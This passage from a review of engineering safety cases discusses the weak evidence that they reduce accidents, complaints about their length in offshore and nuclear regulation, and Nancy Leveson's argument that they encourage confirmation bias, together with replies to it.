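If accident figures cannot show whether safety cases reduce accidents, researchers could test whether writing one helps engineers find dangers, but very few have tried. In 2012 the Health Foundation, a British charity, published a review of safety cases in several industries. It found plenty of experience and expert opinion in their favour but little measurement of their effects. A later study by Rinehart and colleagues, funded by NASA, examined what it would mean for safety cases to "work" and collected the benefits that supporters claim. These benefits are plausible, but experiments are still needed to test them.

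One popular refinement of safety cases is to calculate how confident a reader should be in the safety argument. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway wrote that the inventors of these methods seldom tested them by experiment or against historical cases. Most gave a single example in which the answer looked reasonable. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible answers, and concluded that nobody should rely on them to approve a critical system without more testing.

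Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at the University of York, answer the sceptics with the fair point that nobody has shown whether most other safety activities are effective or worth their cost either. A regulator that waited for controlled trials would have to give up nearly everything it uses now. But companies spent more than £1 billion on the first offshore cases, so it was reasonable to expect better evidence for them than for a cheap checklist.

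### Are safety cases too long to use?

Complaints about the length of safety cases date back almost to the start of the offshore regulations. Managers told the Aberdeen researchers in 1995 that the process was too bureaucratic and that the extra paperwork reached supervisors on the platforms. Companies also struggled to turn a complex technical document into something workers could use. Many workers who wanted more information asked for summaries, or for details about their own part of the installation.

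A safety case that nobody reads can still have improved safety, because the engineers may have found and fixed hazards while writing it. One manager said the regulations had "forced us to go back to first principles". This argument is strongest for a first version written by people who know the plant. It is much weaker for later revisions written by consultants, or for operating limits that staff need to know during a shift.

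A long case can also be useful if engineers keep the full analysis for reference and give each group of workers a short document drawn from it. Britain's nuclear regulator is now trying to shorten safety cases. It could test the result fairly easily by asking operators to find a particular limit, and the reason for it, in an old case and a new one.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument against the method itself. Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so and may overlook signs that it is not. A regulator who reads their argument may start to think the same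 way. Leveson would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, since that is how they find hazards.

The Nimrod safety case fits this description because the people who wrote it believed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* notes that Leveson's criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

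Peter Ladkin, who had criticised the safety case for Europe's new aircraft separation rules, was not convinced. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, he asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft did not suffer badly from the same bias, since they too read evidence from a company that wants approval. Another message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies submit the same evidence for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors treat it in much the same way.

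This is a good reply to the claim that safety cases are uniquely biased. Any company seeking permission has a reason to stress good news, and a list of completed tests can hide a danger as easily as an argument can. But the reply rests on personal experience, and assessors are badly placed to notice a bias they share. Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is real.

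Some of the remedies are already in use. British defence contractors must do work that could uncover evidence against their own claims, and independent assessors can be told to look for the strongest reason to reject a case. Researchers could test Leveson's argument by planting the same faults in several designs, asking some teams to argue that the designs are safe and others to show that they are dangerous, and counting how many faults each team finds.
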